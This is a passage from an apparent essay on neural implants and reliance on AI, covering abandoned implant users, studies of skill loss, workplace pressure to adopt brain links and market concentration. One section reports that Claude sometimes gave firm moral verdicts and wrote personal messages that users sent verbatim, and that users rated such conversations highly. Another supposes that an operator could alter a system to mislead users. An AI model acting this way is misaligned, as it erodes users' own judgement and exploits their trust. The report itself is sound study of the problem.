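Second Sight began phasing out its eye implant, the Argus II, in 2019 and turned to developing a brain implant. It then nearly ran out of money. Users later found that they couldn't get repairs if their implants broke. More than 350 people had received the Argus II, according to Fierce Biotech's *Second Sight's bionic eyes have gone obsolete while still implanted, report finds*.

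Ross Doerr got his Argus II, a bionic eye made by Second Sight, in 2019 and remembers seeing the lights on Christmas trees that year. In early 2020 he learned that he was eligible for software upgrades that might improve his vision further. When he then heard rumours about the company, he called his vision therapist, who told him that it had laid off all its staff and that he wouldn't get the upgrades. IEEE Spectrum reported this in *Their Bionic Eyes are now Obsolete and Unsupported* (2022). In Patient Safety Learning's *Bionic eyes*, Doerr also says that Second Sight didn't contact any of its patients after its financial trouble. He calls the Argus II "fantastic technology" from "a lousy company".

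People considering newer eye implants face the same risk. In July 2026, Science Corporation won approval to sell one in Europe (Landymore, 2026, *Eye Implant That Restores Vision to the Blind Cleared for Sale*). In October the company announced three-year results from a trial of PRIMA, its retinal implant. Of the 18 people whose sight it assessed, 14 could read at least 15 more letters on an eye chart. But 38 people had received the implant, as BCI, Decoded (2026) points out in *A brain implant is not a product until it lasts*, and the results don't show how the other 20 are doing. Even complete results on the implant's durability wouldn't show how long the company will stay in business, which buyers also need to know.

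### Patient 6

Rita Leggett had severe epilepsy from early childhood. In 2010, aged 49, she joined the trial of NeuroVista's implant. Electrodes on the surface of her brain recorded its activity, software looked for patterns that tended to come before a seizure, and a handheld unit warned her in time to take clonazepam, a drug that treats seizures. Star-Telegram's *Tiny computer in woman’s brain changed her life* reports that she had averaged three seizures a month before the trial and had none during its two years.

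Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017) interviewed six of the 15 participants for *Embodiment and Estrangement*, and refer to her as Patient 6. She told them the device had seemed alien at first, but in time "it became me". It let her take a bath or bake safely, and make decisions without worrying about what might happen. Three of the others also felt more confident or in control. Patient 4 ignored the device, and Patient 3 found its constant warnings so distressing that she became depressed.

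NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, and the participants were advised to have their implants removed. Leggett and her husband tried to buy hers and offered to remortgage their house, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article quoted by jmason.ie (2024). Saver and Saver say the company refused partly because the device contained proprietary parts. She was the last participant to have the implant removed, and the *MIT Technology Review* article says the removal was "very much against her will".

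Even if she had bought the implant, she might not have been able to use it for long. Its battery lasted only three years, and with NeuroVista gone, nobody would have replaced it or repaired a broken lead. To keep the device working, she would also have needed to buy parts, software and years of technical help.

*How I became myself after merging with a computer* (Gilbert, Ienca and Cook, 2023) draws on interviews over six years with a woman whose seizures came back after she lost her brain implant. It reports lasting trauma, and years later she still described the loss as that of something precious that could never be replaced. She was arguably worse off than before the implant trial, since she had her old illness and was also grieving the device. Gilbert has criticised other ethicists for exaggerating how implants change people, which makes his account of her more persuasive. But hers is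 a single case, and Vooijs and colleagues note that studies of this kind of harm rarely assessed patients' mental health before surgery, so nobody knows how common it is.

### Noland Arbaugh's threads

Arbaugh's implant partly failed within weeks of his operation in January 2024. Some of the threads pulled out of his brain, and about 870 of the 1,024 electrodes stopped working, according to Popular Science's *85% of Neuralink implant wires are already detached, says patient*. He asked whether Neuralink could remove, fix or replace the implant. The medical team preferred to gather more information and avoid another brain operation.

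Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* (2024) reports that the participant's best daily score for cursor control rose to about 8 bits per second and then fell to about 2. The score comes from a task in which he selects targets on a grid. The engineers changed the software to make better use of the combined activity of groups of neurons, improved how it turned signals into cursor movements and redesigned the interface. His scores returned to about 8, close to the roughly 10 that Neuralink's engineers get with a mouse.

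The figures are the company's own, and each day's best score may be higher than his usual one. The recovery is still impressive because he had only about 150 working electrodes left. It also shows how much an implant's usefulness can depend on software. Arbaugh avoided a second operation because Neuralink had engineers who knew his device and were willing to work on it for weeks. If the company had closed that spring, he might have been stuck at 2 bits per second.

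Outsiders also had to rely on Neuralink to learn about the problem. The company appears to have published its account only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*.

### What a maker could charge

A company whose users can't easily leave can charge them more than a competitor would. Suppose that switching to an equally good rival costs a user $60,000: $40,000 for surgery, $12,000 for training and $8,000 for the things they can't do while they learn. Suppose too that they have just received a device that will last eight years. These figures are illustrative, although the cost of surgery matches the estimate for replacing a spinal cord stimulator. Ignoring discounting (the lower value people place on money they will pay or receive later), the most the maker can charge above the rival's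 price before leaving pays is

$60,000 ÷ 8 years = $7,500 a year

The maker could also use this power to impose worse terms. If it started selling recordings of the user's brain activity, a user who would pay $5,000 a year to prevent this would still be better off staying with the maker.

The user's position improves when the device wears out, because they then need surgery whichever maker they choose. The only remaining cost of switching is the $20,000 for training and lost function, so the limit falls to $2,500 a year.

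Competition for new customers could also help. A maker that expects to overcharge its users later can afford to sell them the first device cheaply, and in theory the discount could make up for everything they overpay. But patients would have to foresee the later charges. Saver and Saver cite a study in which about a third of implant participants couldn't remember discussing post-trial access, even a few days or weeks after the conversation. Zhao and Lin add that people can't know before surgery how much they will come to rely on a device.

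If there is no rival device, as with the headache stimulator, the limit on price depends on what the device is worth to the user and how much they can pay. Leggett, for example, was prepared to remortgage her house.

None of the makers described in this section is known to have exploited its users in this way. Their users suffered because companies closed or lost interest, so abandonment is the better-documented danger today. Insurers and public health systems can bargain over prices for thousands of patients at once, and a company known for overcharging would find it harder to attract new patients. But overcharging could become a bigger problem if implants become profitable consumer products that people pay for themselves.

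### When dependence is a reasonable trade

Many users think the benefits are well worth relying on a company. Arbaugh needed a carer to put his old mouth stick in place, he had to sit upright to use it, and long sessions could give him pressure sores. He can use the implant while lying in bed, and says he no longer needs his family "at all hours of the day and night". He once used it for 69 hours in a week, about half of them in research sessions. By September 2025 he was studying neuroscience, had started a business and was travelling abroad, according to *The first person to get a Neuralink chip in his brain* (Smith, 2025). Before the implant, he left the house only a couple of times a year.

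Casey Harrell, known as T15, works full time with the help of his brain implant. In PsyPost's *Unprecedented brain implant allows paralyzed man to completely control his computer*, he says the implant lets him communicate more naturally than any other technology he has tried, and describes a fuller life with friends, family and colleagues.

These are success stories, and people whose implants disappoint them are less likely to appear in the news. But they show that dependence is not a harm in itself. Arbaugh already depended on other people for almost everything. He now relies more on Neuralink and less on his family, and he has much more freedom than if he had been refused the implant to protect his independence.

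Needing a device is less of a problem if users can get help from someone other than its maker, as they can with glasses. Users of the Argus II retinal implant had no other source of help when its maker, Second Sight, stopped repairs.

People who choose to depend on an implant need continued support to do so safely. In the BROADEN trial, St. Jude Medical tested brain stimulation for severe depression. It ended the trial when six months of results showed no significant benefit over a control group. Even so, 44 participants thought their implants had helped and asked to keep them. The company had agreed to pay for removal or a rechargeable battery, but not for maintenance or further surgery, which some participants couldn't afford.

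Before agreeing to surgery, a patient could ask what would happen if the maker closed or doubled its prices. If another clinic could maintain the implant, or the patient could return to an older aid without much hardship, relying on the implant may be worthwhile. If the only reassurance is that the company would never do either, the patient is relying on its goodwill as well as its technology.

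## What reliance on AI does to skill and judgement

No healthy person has a link between their brain and an AI system, so the evidence on what reliance does to users comes from people who use AI through screens. Nobody has tested whether the results carry over to people with a link.

Patients with implants are a poor guide to how relying on AI affects skill and judgement. T15, the man with ALS who speaks through a decoder, had already lost his speech to the disease, so using the decoder isn't eroding it. A healthy person who lets an AI system write, plan or reason for them still has those skills and could lose them.

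### Learning with the answers to hand

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial, held at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. The researchers divided about fifty maths classes, with nearly 1,000 pupils, into three groups. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils worked through practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. One group practised with only textbooks and notes. Another had a chatbot built on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had a version that gave hints instead of answers, using solutions and common mistakes supplied by their teachers.

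Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice, but 17% lower in the exam. The exam gap was about 5 marks out of 100, since the textbook group averaged 32. The version of the chatbot that gave hints raised practice scores by 127% and made no significant difference to exam scores.

The plain chatbot got only about half the practice problems right. Its logical errors badly hurt practice scores but had no significant further effect on the exam, which suggests that the harm to learning didn't come mainly from pupils picking up wrong methods. Bastani and colleagues think pupils mostly used the chatbot as a crutch. The most common message pupils sent was "What is the answer?" Those with the plain chatbot also didn't think they had learned less than anyone else.

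The exam came straight after the practice, so it measured what pupils failed to learn in one lesson. It couldn't show whether they would lose something they already knew.

Adults can do worse after even less time with AI. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In one, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some people had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for the others, and skipped nearly twice as many.

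Part of that gap may have arisen because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants from the unaided group, but weak participants with GPT-5 could pass by copying its answers. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a pretest instead, the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

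In the repeat experiment, participants who mostly asked GPT-5 for answers solved 65% of the final problems, and those who asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this gap doesn't show that hints are safe. Those who reported not using it at all solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had access to it. Both groups had worked without AI, so the difference probably reflects existing differences between the people in them, even though an easy pretest hadn't revealed any.

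Fifteen minutes is too short a time for the participants to have forgotten how to do fractions, so they had either missed some practice or become used to quick answers and stopped trying as hard. They also had little reason to try, since their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, looked at a skill that people need for checking an AI system's work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a set of programming tools that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others. (The paper's own figure, 4.15 marks out of 27, implies a slightly smaller gap of about 15 percentage points.)

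The gap was widest on debugging, or finding out why code doesn't work. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The four people who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. The average was 86% for two people who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood. These groups are far too small to show which habit is best, and a quiz straight after the task doesn't measure whether the lower scorers would have caught up within a month.

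In the first trial run, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about a quarter of participants still did, and the researchers had to switch to another recruitment platform and record people's screens.

### A trial in which AI helped

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) found the opposite. In the study, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. On a test immediately afterwards, students who could use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56%. A week later, when no one could use AI, they still scored 5.1 points higher.

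The AI group spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching for information. This may explain why the result differs from the Turkish one. The knowledge tests didn't measure drafting, so students could hand some of it to AI and spend longer on the material. In Turkey, the chatbot did the kind of problem-solving that the exam tested.

The effect also varied with how students used AI. Those who mainly had it write for them produced better essays in the first session, but the advantage was gone a week later. The tests had only five questions each. Students with AI also broke the rules more often on the first test, although Contractor and Reyes think this accounts for at most a modest share of the gain.

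These experiments cannot show the effects of years of use. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a tool for people worried by their own reliance on AI, summarises an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily answer. They also did worse on later supervised questions, and the effect lasted. Other changes in schooling may have contributed, but one would expect this pattern if the Turkish result also held outside an experiment.

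### Doctors with decades of practice

People who already have a skill might be safer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics, who had an average of about 28 years' experience. The doctors examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. It came on automatically, but only on some dates, so the doctors still did some examinations without it.

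In the three months before the AI system arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. With AI they found one in only 25.3%, so there was no sign that the system had made them better than before.

The study had no control group. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to see other patients, and their examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors seeing different patients might have found fewer adenomas without any effect from AI. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed.

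Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no significant loss of skill. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of colonoscopies before the AI period and 27.2% after it. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had AI, but the improvement didn't clearly last.

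Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from AI, and people are unlikely to become dependent on a tool that doesn't help them. But the Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss, because its margin of error includes a drop of about five percentage points among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish one.

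A longer study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection did not decline over three years, which the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues note that any natural improvement over such a long period could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on lost skill in only one study, the Polish one, so the common claim that AI is deskilling doctors has little direct support.

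### Brain recordings of essay writers

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) drew wide attention because it seemed to show reduced effort in the brain itself. The researchers had 54 people write essays while wearing EEG caps. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and the rest used neither. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how strongly the signals at different electrodes are related. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting from them. When some of them wrote without ChatGPT in a later session, their results didn't fully recover. The researchers called this lingering effect "cognitive debt".

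*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the original study needed about 159 participants, but only 18 took part in the final session. Its researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical analyses without clearly explaining how they corrected for chance findings. They also reported opposite results for quoting in the final session in different parts of their paper. In one frequency band, the ChatGPT group seemed to have a larger number of strong connections than the people writing unaided.

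Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, since weaker connectivity can reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. The quoting result is easier to believe, because people will struggle to remember a sentence they didn't write, but it doesn't show that they had become worse at remembering or writing. People who used the search engine could quote their essays about as well as those with no help, so using a tool didn't cause the problem by itself.

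### How a loss stays hidden

People build and maintain skills through practice. When an AI system does the work, the person gets less practice, so the skill develops more slowly or fades. Their results stay the same or improve in the meantime, so nobody has a reason to look for a problem, and the weakness appears only when the AI's help stops.

The studies provide better evidence of missed learning than of lost skill. The Turkish pupils and the programmers clearly missed some learning, but the Polish doctors may have just looked less carefully, without forgetting how to look. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. A careless habit can presumably be corrected faster than a lost skill can be rebuilt, which would fit the Norwegian result.

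Many skills can fade without much harm. Few people still remember their friends' phone numbers, but they can keep a copy on paper, and if a stored number is wrong, they find out when a stranger answers. Losing the skill to spot an adenoma is more harmful. A doctor who misses one may not find out for years, and if the AI system missed it too, only the doctor's own skill could have caught the mistake.

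How much this matters depends on how good the AI system is. The share of mistakes that get through is

AI error rate × (1 − share of errors the user catches)

Suppose an AI system is wrong 5% of the time and its user catches 80% of the errors. Mistakes then get through 1% of the time. If the user's skill fades until they catch only 40%, the figure rises to 3%. But if the system also improves until it is wrong only 1% of the time, the figure falls to 0.6%, which is lower than the original 1%.

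The best argument for not worrying too much is that AI has become more accurate. GPT-4 got half of the Turkish pupils' problems wrong, while current models would rarely get school maths wrong, so checking them is less useful than it was. However, a better system's remaining errors may be harder to spot, and its average accuracy doesn't help during an outage. The argument also assumes that errors are accidental. If an operator changed the system to mislead people, its past accuracy would make them less likely to check its answers.

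### Handing over judgement

People can also rely on AI for decisions about how to live, which may have no correct answer to check against. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used automated methods to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort users' view of reality, lead them to value judgements that weren't really theirs, or get them to act against their own values.

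Severe cases occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were much more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In some, Claude gave firm moral verdicts on people it knew only from the user's account. In others, it wrote entire personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm, so a company that trained its system purely on user ratings might make the problem worse.

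The researchers measured only the potential for harm. A transcript can't show whether someone would have made a better decision alone, or had already thought it over and only wanted help with the wording. Asking for advice is often sensible, because a friend can have better judgement than someone who is upset. The worry is about people who no longer form a view before asking, because they have nothing to compare the advice with. Nobody has shown that this weakens judgement over time the way missed practice weakens a skill, although it seems plausible.

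### What a neural link would change

A link could make it easier to ask for help. Shen and Tamkin watched programmers reread the instructions and rewrite their questions, sometimes for several minutes, and think this effort may have helped the programmers learn. They expect a larger loss of knowledge with tools that complete code automatically, because users don't have to compose a question. A link that offered an answer whenever it detected someone was stuck would remove even more of that effort. If people do some of their thinking while they type, a faster link would also reduce that thinking.

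An easier link to AI might instead help people who want to learn, since they could ask for explanations as well as answers. The students in Contractor and Reyes's trial who used AI to explain things kept their gains. So the effect would depend partly on what the assistant offers by default. This is an inference from AI use on screens, as nobody has compared explanations with answers in an implant.

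Constant access to AI would make lost skills harder to notice. Researchers found such losses in schools and clinics by taking AI away, or by comparing days with and without it. Someone with a permanent link might never have an unaided day, and would not discover what they could no longer do until the device failed, as Noland Arbaugh's partly did. Aviation already has a similar problem. Bastani and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they could still fly without it.

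Suggestions sent through a link might also feel like the user's own thoughts. Some evidence for this comes from experiments on the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action. In a 1999 experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, a participant and an accomplice of the researchers together moved a cursor over pictures of objects. The accomplice sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular object. If participants had heard that object's name a few seconds earlier, they were more inclined to feel that they had meant to stop there.

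Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported in 2009 that stimulating the parietal cortex of patients during brain surgery gave them an urge to move a hand or foot. With a stronger current, some felt that they had moved although their muscles were inactive. Nancy Smith, whose implant played piano notes before she was aware of trying to play them, had roughly the reverse experience. The intention was hers, but the action didn't feel like her own.

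These experiments show that people can't always tell where an intention came from, although an urge to move a hand is much simpler than an opinion about a job offer. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) argue that an AI system connected to the brain could steer a choice within milliseconds, before the user knew of any influence. They offer no experiment to show this, and they accept that current systems can't read arbitrary thoughts.

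If such steering became possible, it would make checking harder than it is with a chatbot. Someone reading an answer on a screen knows that it came from outside and can decide how far to trust it, but they may have no reason to question an idea that seems to be their own. The Turkish pupils misjudged how much they had learned even though they could see exactly what the chatbot had told them.

### When a tool is part of the mind

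The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers would question whether relying on a tool means losing anything. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), they imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address. Another visitor, Inga, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

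A tool must meet several conditions to count as part of someone's mind. Otto always has his notebook with him, can easily find what he needs in it and automatically trusts what he reads. He also wrote the entries himself after accepting them as true, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this condition is necessary.

On this view, testing someone without their AI system could be like testing Otto without his notebook. It would measure the damage from removing part of a mind, and we would learn little about how well the whole mind works. This is a good reply to people who count only unaided performance as real. Biological memory is unreliable too, and Rita Leggett came to feel that her implant was part of her. It would be odd to tell her that her confidence didn't count because it depended on a device.

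But suppose someone else can edit Otto's notebook while he sleeps. If they change an address, he will go to the wrong street as confidently as before. The automatic trust that helps make the notebook part of his mind also leaves him defenceless against whoever edits it. An AI system is more like the editable notebook than the original, because its operator can change it at any time and it gives answers the user has never seen, let alone accepted.

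Parents, advertisers and other people also shape our memories and beliefs, as Clark and Chalmers could reply, but none of them can rewrite a person's memory overnight. If a link really were part of someone's mind, changing it for the operator's benefit would interfere with the person, which is worse than changing an ordinary product. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want these systems to owe users loyalty, care and confidentiality, as a doctor or lawyer does. A client can get a second opinion if a lawyer's advice seems wrong, but a user who no longer has the skill to judge the system's advice might never suspect that they need one.

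## Why people might be unable to refuse, and why one provider might win

A healthy person can refuse a neural link today and lose nothing. If links made colleagues and competitors better at their jobs, refusing could put a person at a disadvantage at work. People who accepted a link under that pressure might then find that only one company offered one worth having. All of this could happen without anyone being ordered to get a link, so a legal right to refuse might not be enough to keep the choice free.

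### Two workers and one pool of clients

Suppose Ana and Ben compete for the same clients, who spend 20 in total, and each earns 10. A link costs its user the equivalent of 2 in surgery, fees and lost privacy, but lets the user take 4 in business from a rival without one.

| | Ben refuses | Ben adopts |
|---|---|---|
| Ana refuses | Ana 10, Ben 10 | Ana 6, Ben 12 |
| Ana adopts | Ana 12, Ben 6 | Ana 8, Ben 8 |

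If Ben refuses, Ana gets 12 by adopting and 10 by refusing. If he adopts, she gets 8 by adopting and 6 by refusing. Adopting is better for her whatever he does, and the same is true for him. So both adopt, neither wins any business from the other, and each gets 8 instead of the 10 they would have got if both had refused. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The trap depends on one person's gains coming at a rival's expense. If a link instead let Ana produce 3 more without taking anything from Ben, she would have 11 after paying for it. Ben could keep his 10, or adopt a link and get 11 too. Someone who used a link only to enjoy music more would put no pressure on anyone else.

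Most jobs are a mixture. Let g be the new value that a link creates for its user, t the amount it takes from a rival without one, and c its cost. A worker gains from adopting whenever g + t is more than c. But if both adopt, the amounts they take from each other cancel out, and each is left with g − c. They therefore both adopt, and both lose by it, when

g < c < g + t

In the example, g is 0, c is 2 and t is 4. The cost can also differ between people. Suppose g is 3 and t is 4, and Ana puts the cost at 5 because she dreads brain surgery, while Ben puts it at 2. Both still adopt the link, but Ben ends up with 11 and Ana with 8. Reluctant people can be pressured into getting a link even when it is good for most people.

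The example leaves out the clients, who may get better or cheaper work from a race that harms the workers. It also assumes that the link is useful, although nobody has shown that an implant makes a healthy person better at any job.

### What people want when nobody is pressing them

Few people say they want a brain implant to improve their thinking. In Pew Research Center's *AI and Human Enhancement* (2022), 78% of American adults said they would not want a chip that helped them process information better, and 20% said they would. More thought widespread use would be bad for society (56%) than good (13%). Searching the internet by thought, which is closer to a link with AI, also had more opponents (42%) than supporters (25%). *Computer chip technology* (Simeon, 2024) reports a YouGov survey across 17 markets in which 20% of people said they would consider having a chip in their brain.

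Surgery seems to be a large part of why people are reluctant to use brain implants. Grinschgl, Kohlmeier and Neubauer (2026), in *Individual differences and motives for the acceptance of cognitive enhancement*, asked 203 people in Graz, Austria, how willing they were to use seven methods of improving their thinking. An implanted interface scored lowest, averaging 2.31 on a six-point scale, although that wasn't significantly below gene editing. Memory training averaged 4.80.

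*The effect of moral evaluations on the intention to use human augmentation* (Wehrle, Krahnen and colleagues, 2026) found a warmer response to wearable devices among 1,142 people in Germany, who rated their intention to use them at 4.63 out of 7 on average. That average includes devices that restore a lost ability, which people liked better. They were less keen on devices that improve concentration than on ones that help with sight or hand control. Pew asked different questions, so we can't compare the two studies' scores directly. But 53% of Pew's respondents said that brain chips would be more acceptable without surgery, which suggests that a headband could spread much further than an implant.

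All these surveys ask people to imagine a free choice. Ana might tell a pollster that she didn't want a link, and then get one when Ben did. Many of Pew's respondents seem to expect this. About 62% thought widespread brain chips would probably or definitely make people more productive at work, and about 60% thought most people would feel pressure to get one.

### Employers and armies

Some American states have banned employers from requiring staff to have implanted devices, according to Pew Research Center, which describes the laws as pre-emptive. Such a ban would not help Ana, who is under pressure from a competitor, or stop an employer from setting targets that only people with links could meet. *Projections and the Potential Societal Impact of the Future of Neurotechnologies* warns that a useful device could become an explicit or implicit job requirement, and compares it with the computers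 that many employers already expect their staff to use. The comparison is fair, except that workers can leave a computer at the office but not an implanted device.

Early pressure is more likely in the armed forces, because soldiers follow orders and the gains in a war come at an enemy's expense. For *Neuroenhancements in the Military* (2022), Sattler, Jacobs and colleagues surveyed 332 people at a British staff college, nearly all of them officers. About 74% agreed that personnel should be able to refuse an order to take pills that improve performance, and 89% agreed that personnel should decide freely whether to join military research on neural implants. Support for refusing pills was weaker among officers who wanted the military to supply the pills and among those who had deployed more often.

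The results are encouraging, but Sattler and colleagues didn't ask whether soldiers should be free to refuse a proven implant outside a research study. They point out that American military law already requires soldiers to accept medical treatment that makes them fit for duty, though experimental treatments are a harder case.

Soldiers may face pressure to accept an enhancement even if no one orders them to. Hereth, de Boisboissel and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security*, describe how soldiers who decline could lose promotions or good postings, or seem disloyal to their unit. They also worry that a soldier who refused a device meant to prevent trauma might later find it harder to get treatment for trauma. These concerns are the judgements of 33 experts consulted in 2022, not observed cases. The experts expected problems of coercion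 and consent to matter most within five to ten years.

Current military work is more modest. *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) reports a $1.2 million project in which the US Air Force and the start-up Neurable are studying whether headphones fitted with electrodes can track service members' mental fitness. The headphones monitor people but don't enhance them. No army or employer yet has an enhancing link to impose, so the evidence that people would be pressured to adopt one comes from reasoning and expectations.

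### Why a leader might pull further ahead

People who feel they must have a link would at least be safer with several providers to choose from. But a market can end up with only one, as the economist W. Brian Arthur explained in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

In Arthur's model, customers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two products. Some naturally prefer product A and others product B, but each product also becomes more valuable as more people use it. Suppose A's fans value it at 10 and B at 8, and every existing user adds 0.1 to a product's value. If a run of B's fans happens to put B more than 20 users ahead, those extra users add more than 2 to its value. Even A's fans then choose B, so B's lead can only grow. The winner may have been lucky early on, and may not be the product that would have served people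 best in the long run.

In 1990, Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the claim that a worse product can win. They argued that the favourite example, the standard keyboard layout, rests on poor evidence that its rival was better. Even if they are right, one good product could still win and then face little competition.

For neural links, the extra value might come from pooled brain data. A company with more users can record more brain activity, train a better decoder and so attract more users. *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) describes this approach at Conduit, a start-up that wants to turn thoughts into text without surgery. The company records people's brain activity along with what they write, and trains models to predict text with a similar meaning. Each doubling of the hours of data improves the match by about the same amount.

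When improvement is logarithmic, each tenfold increase in data brings the same gain, so going from 10,000 to 100,000 hours helps only as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Suppose a leader has 100,000 hours and its rival has 10,000. If each company then records another 100,000 hours, the leader has less than twice as much data as the rival, and its performance advantage shrinks to about a quarter of what it was. The leader keeps its full advantage only if it keeps collecting ten times as much data as the rival. Pooled data therefore favours the biggest company, but less strongly than in Arthur's model, where every new user adds the same benefit.

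Bashkansky works for Conduit and doesn't give the accuracy of its decoder, so even this trend needs independent checking. The trend may also matter less for implants, which pick up a much clearer signal. T15's speech decoder needed only half an hour of his own data to get started, and a newcomer wouldn't need a million users to match that.

For implants, getting permission to sell one may be a bigger obstacle. China's NEO is so far the only invasive implant for movement approved for routine use, and rivals will need years of trials before they can be approved too. The first company to win approval in a country could have the market to itself for a while, even if its decoder were no better than anyone else's.

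### One owner for the implant and the AI

A company could also extend its power from one product to another. Elon Musk founded both Neuralink and the AI company xAI, which has been part of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, since February 2026, according to International Business Times UK. Bradford Smith, who cannot speak, moves a cursor with a Neuralink implant, drafts replies with xAI's chatbot Grok and has posted them on X. Musk therefore controls the businesses behind the implant, the chatbot and the platform. Smith could still use the cursor to open a rival's chatbot.

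Merge Labs has similar ties to OpenAI through Sam Altman and OpenAI's investment, and OpenAI plans to work with Merge on AI models for research. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Backs Merge Labs in Push Toward Brain-Computer Interfaces*, OpenAI led Merge's first funding round but did not disclose how much it invested. OpenAI describes itself only as a participant in the round. When it announced the investment, it didn't discuss whether Merge's future devices would also work with other companies' models.

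A company that controlled both the implant and the AI system could make its own AI system the default, give it a cleaner signal than rivals receive, or sell the two together at a discount. Users who disliked the AI system would then have to put up with it or have another operation. But shutting out rivals would make the implant less attractive to people who prefer a different AI system, so a maker with strong competitors might do better by letting rival AI systems use the implant.

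The format of a device's output could matter more than who owns the device. A decoder that produces text works with any chatbot. Bashkansky predicts that by 2030 AI companies will train their models to take in Conduit's encoded brain data directly, which would let people communicate mental images as well as words. Users could still choose between AI systems, but those systems would all depend on Conduit's encoding, and a rival headband might not work with any of them.

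The market for AI models could also become concentrated even if people could choose from many implants. Synchron already uses an OpenAI model to draft replies. If Synchron, Merge and several other makers all relied on the same model, their customers would belong to one central AI network despite having different implants.

### Reasons to expect several providers

Today's AI market is somewhat reassuring because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all offer leading models, and anyone with enough computing power can download and run models that are nearly as good. The research group Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models have trailed the best service-only models by an average of four months since January 2026.

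*How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds that open models are four to six months behind on tests whose questions are public, but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably a better guide to real ability.

Even a ten-month lag would hardly matter for many uses of a neural link. Working out whether someone meant "horse" or "hearse" doesn't require the newest model. T15's decoder runs on computers in his home, so the basic step of turning brain signals into text doesn't require a company's data centre. The largest downloadable models are too big for most homes, but several competing firms can host the same one, so a user who falls out with one firm can switch to another and keep the same model.

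A small lag matters more when people compete. If clients go to whoever has the best AI system, Ana may feel unable to use one that is a few months behind Ben's, even if she trusts its provider more. Pressure to adopt a link could then become pressure to adopt the leading provider's link. But one company would capture the market only if its lead lasted, and the downloadable models suggest that leads in AI are short. A lasting monopoly looks more likely in implants than in the AI systems connected to them, because switching suppliers requires surgery and new implants take years to be approved.

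### Institutions that no longer need people

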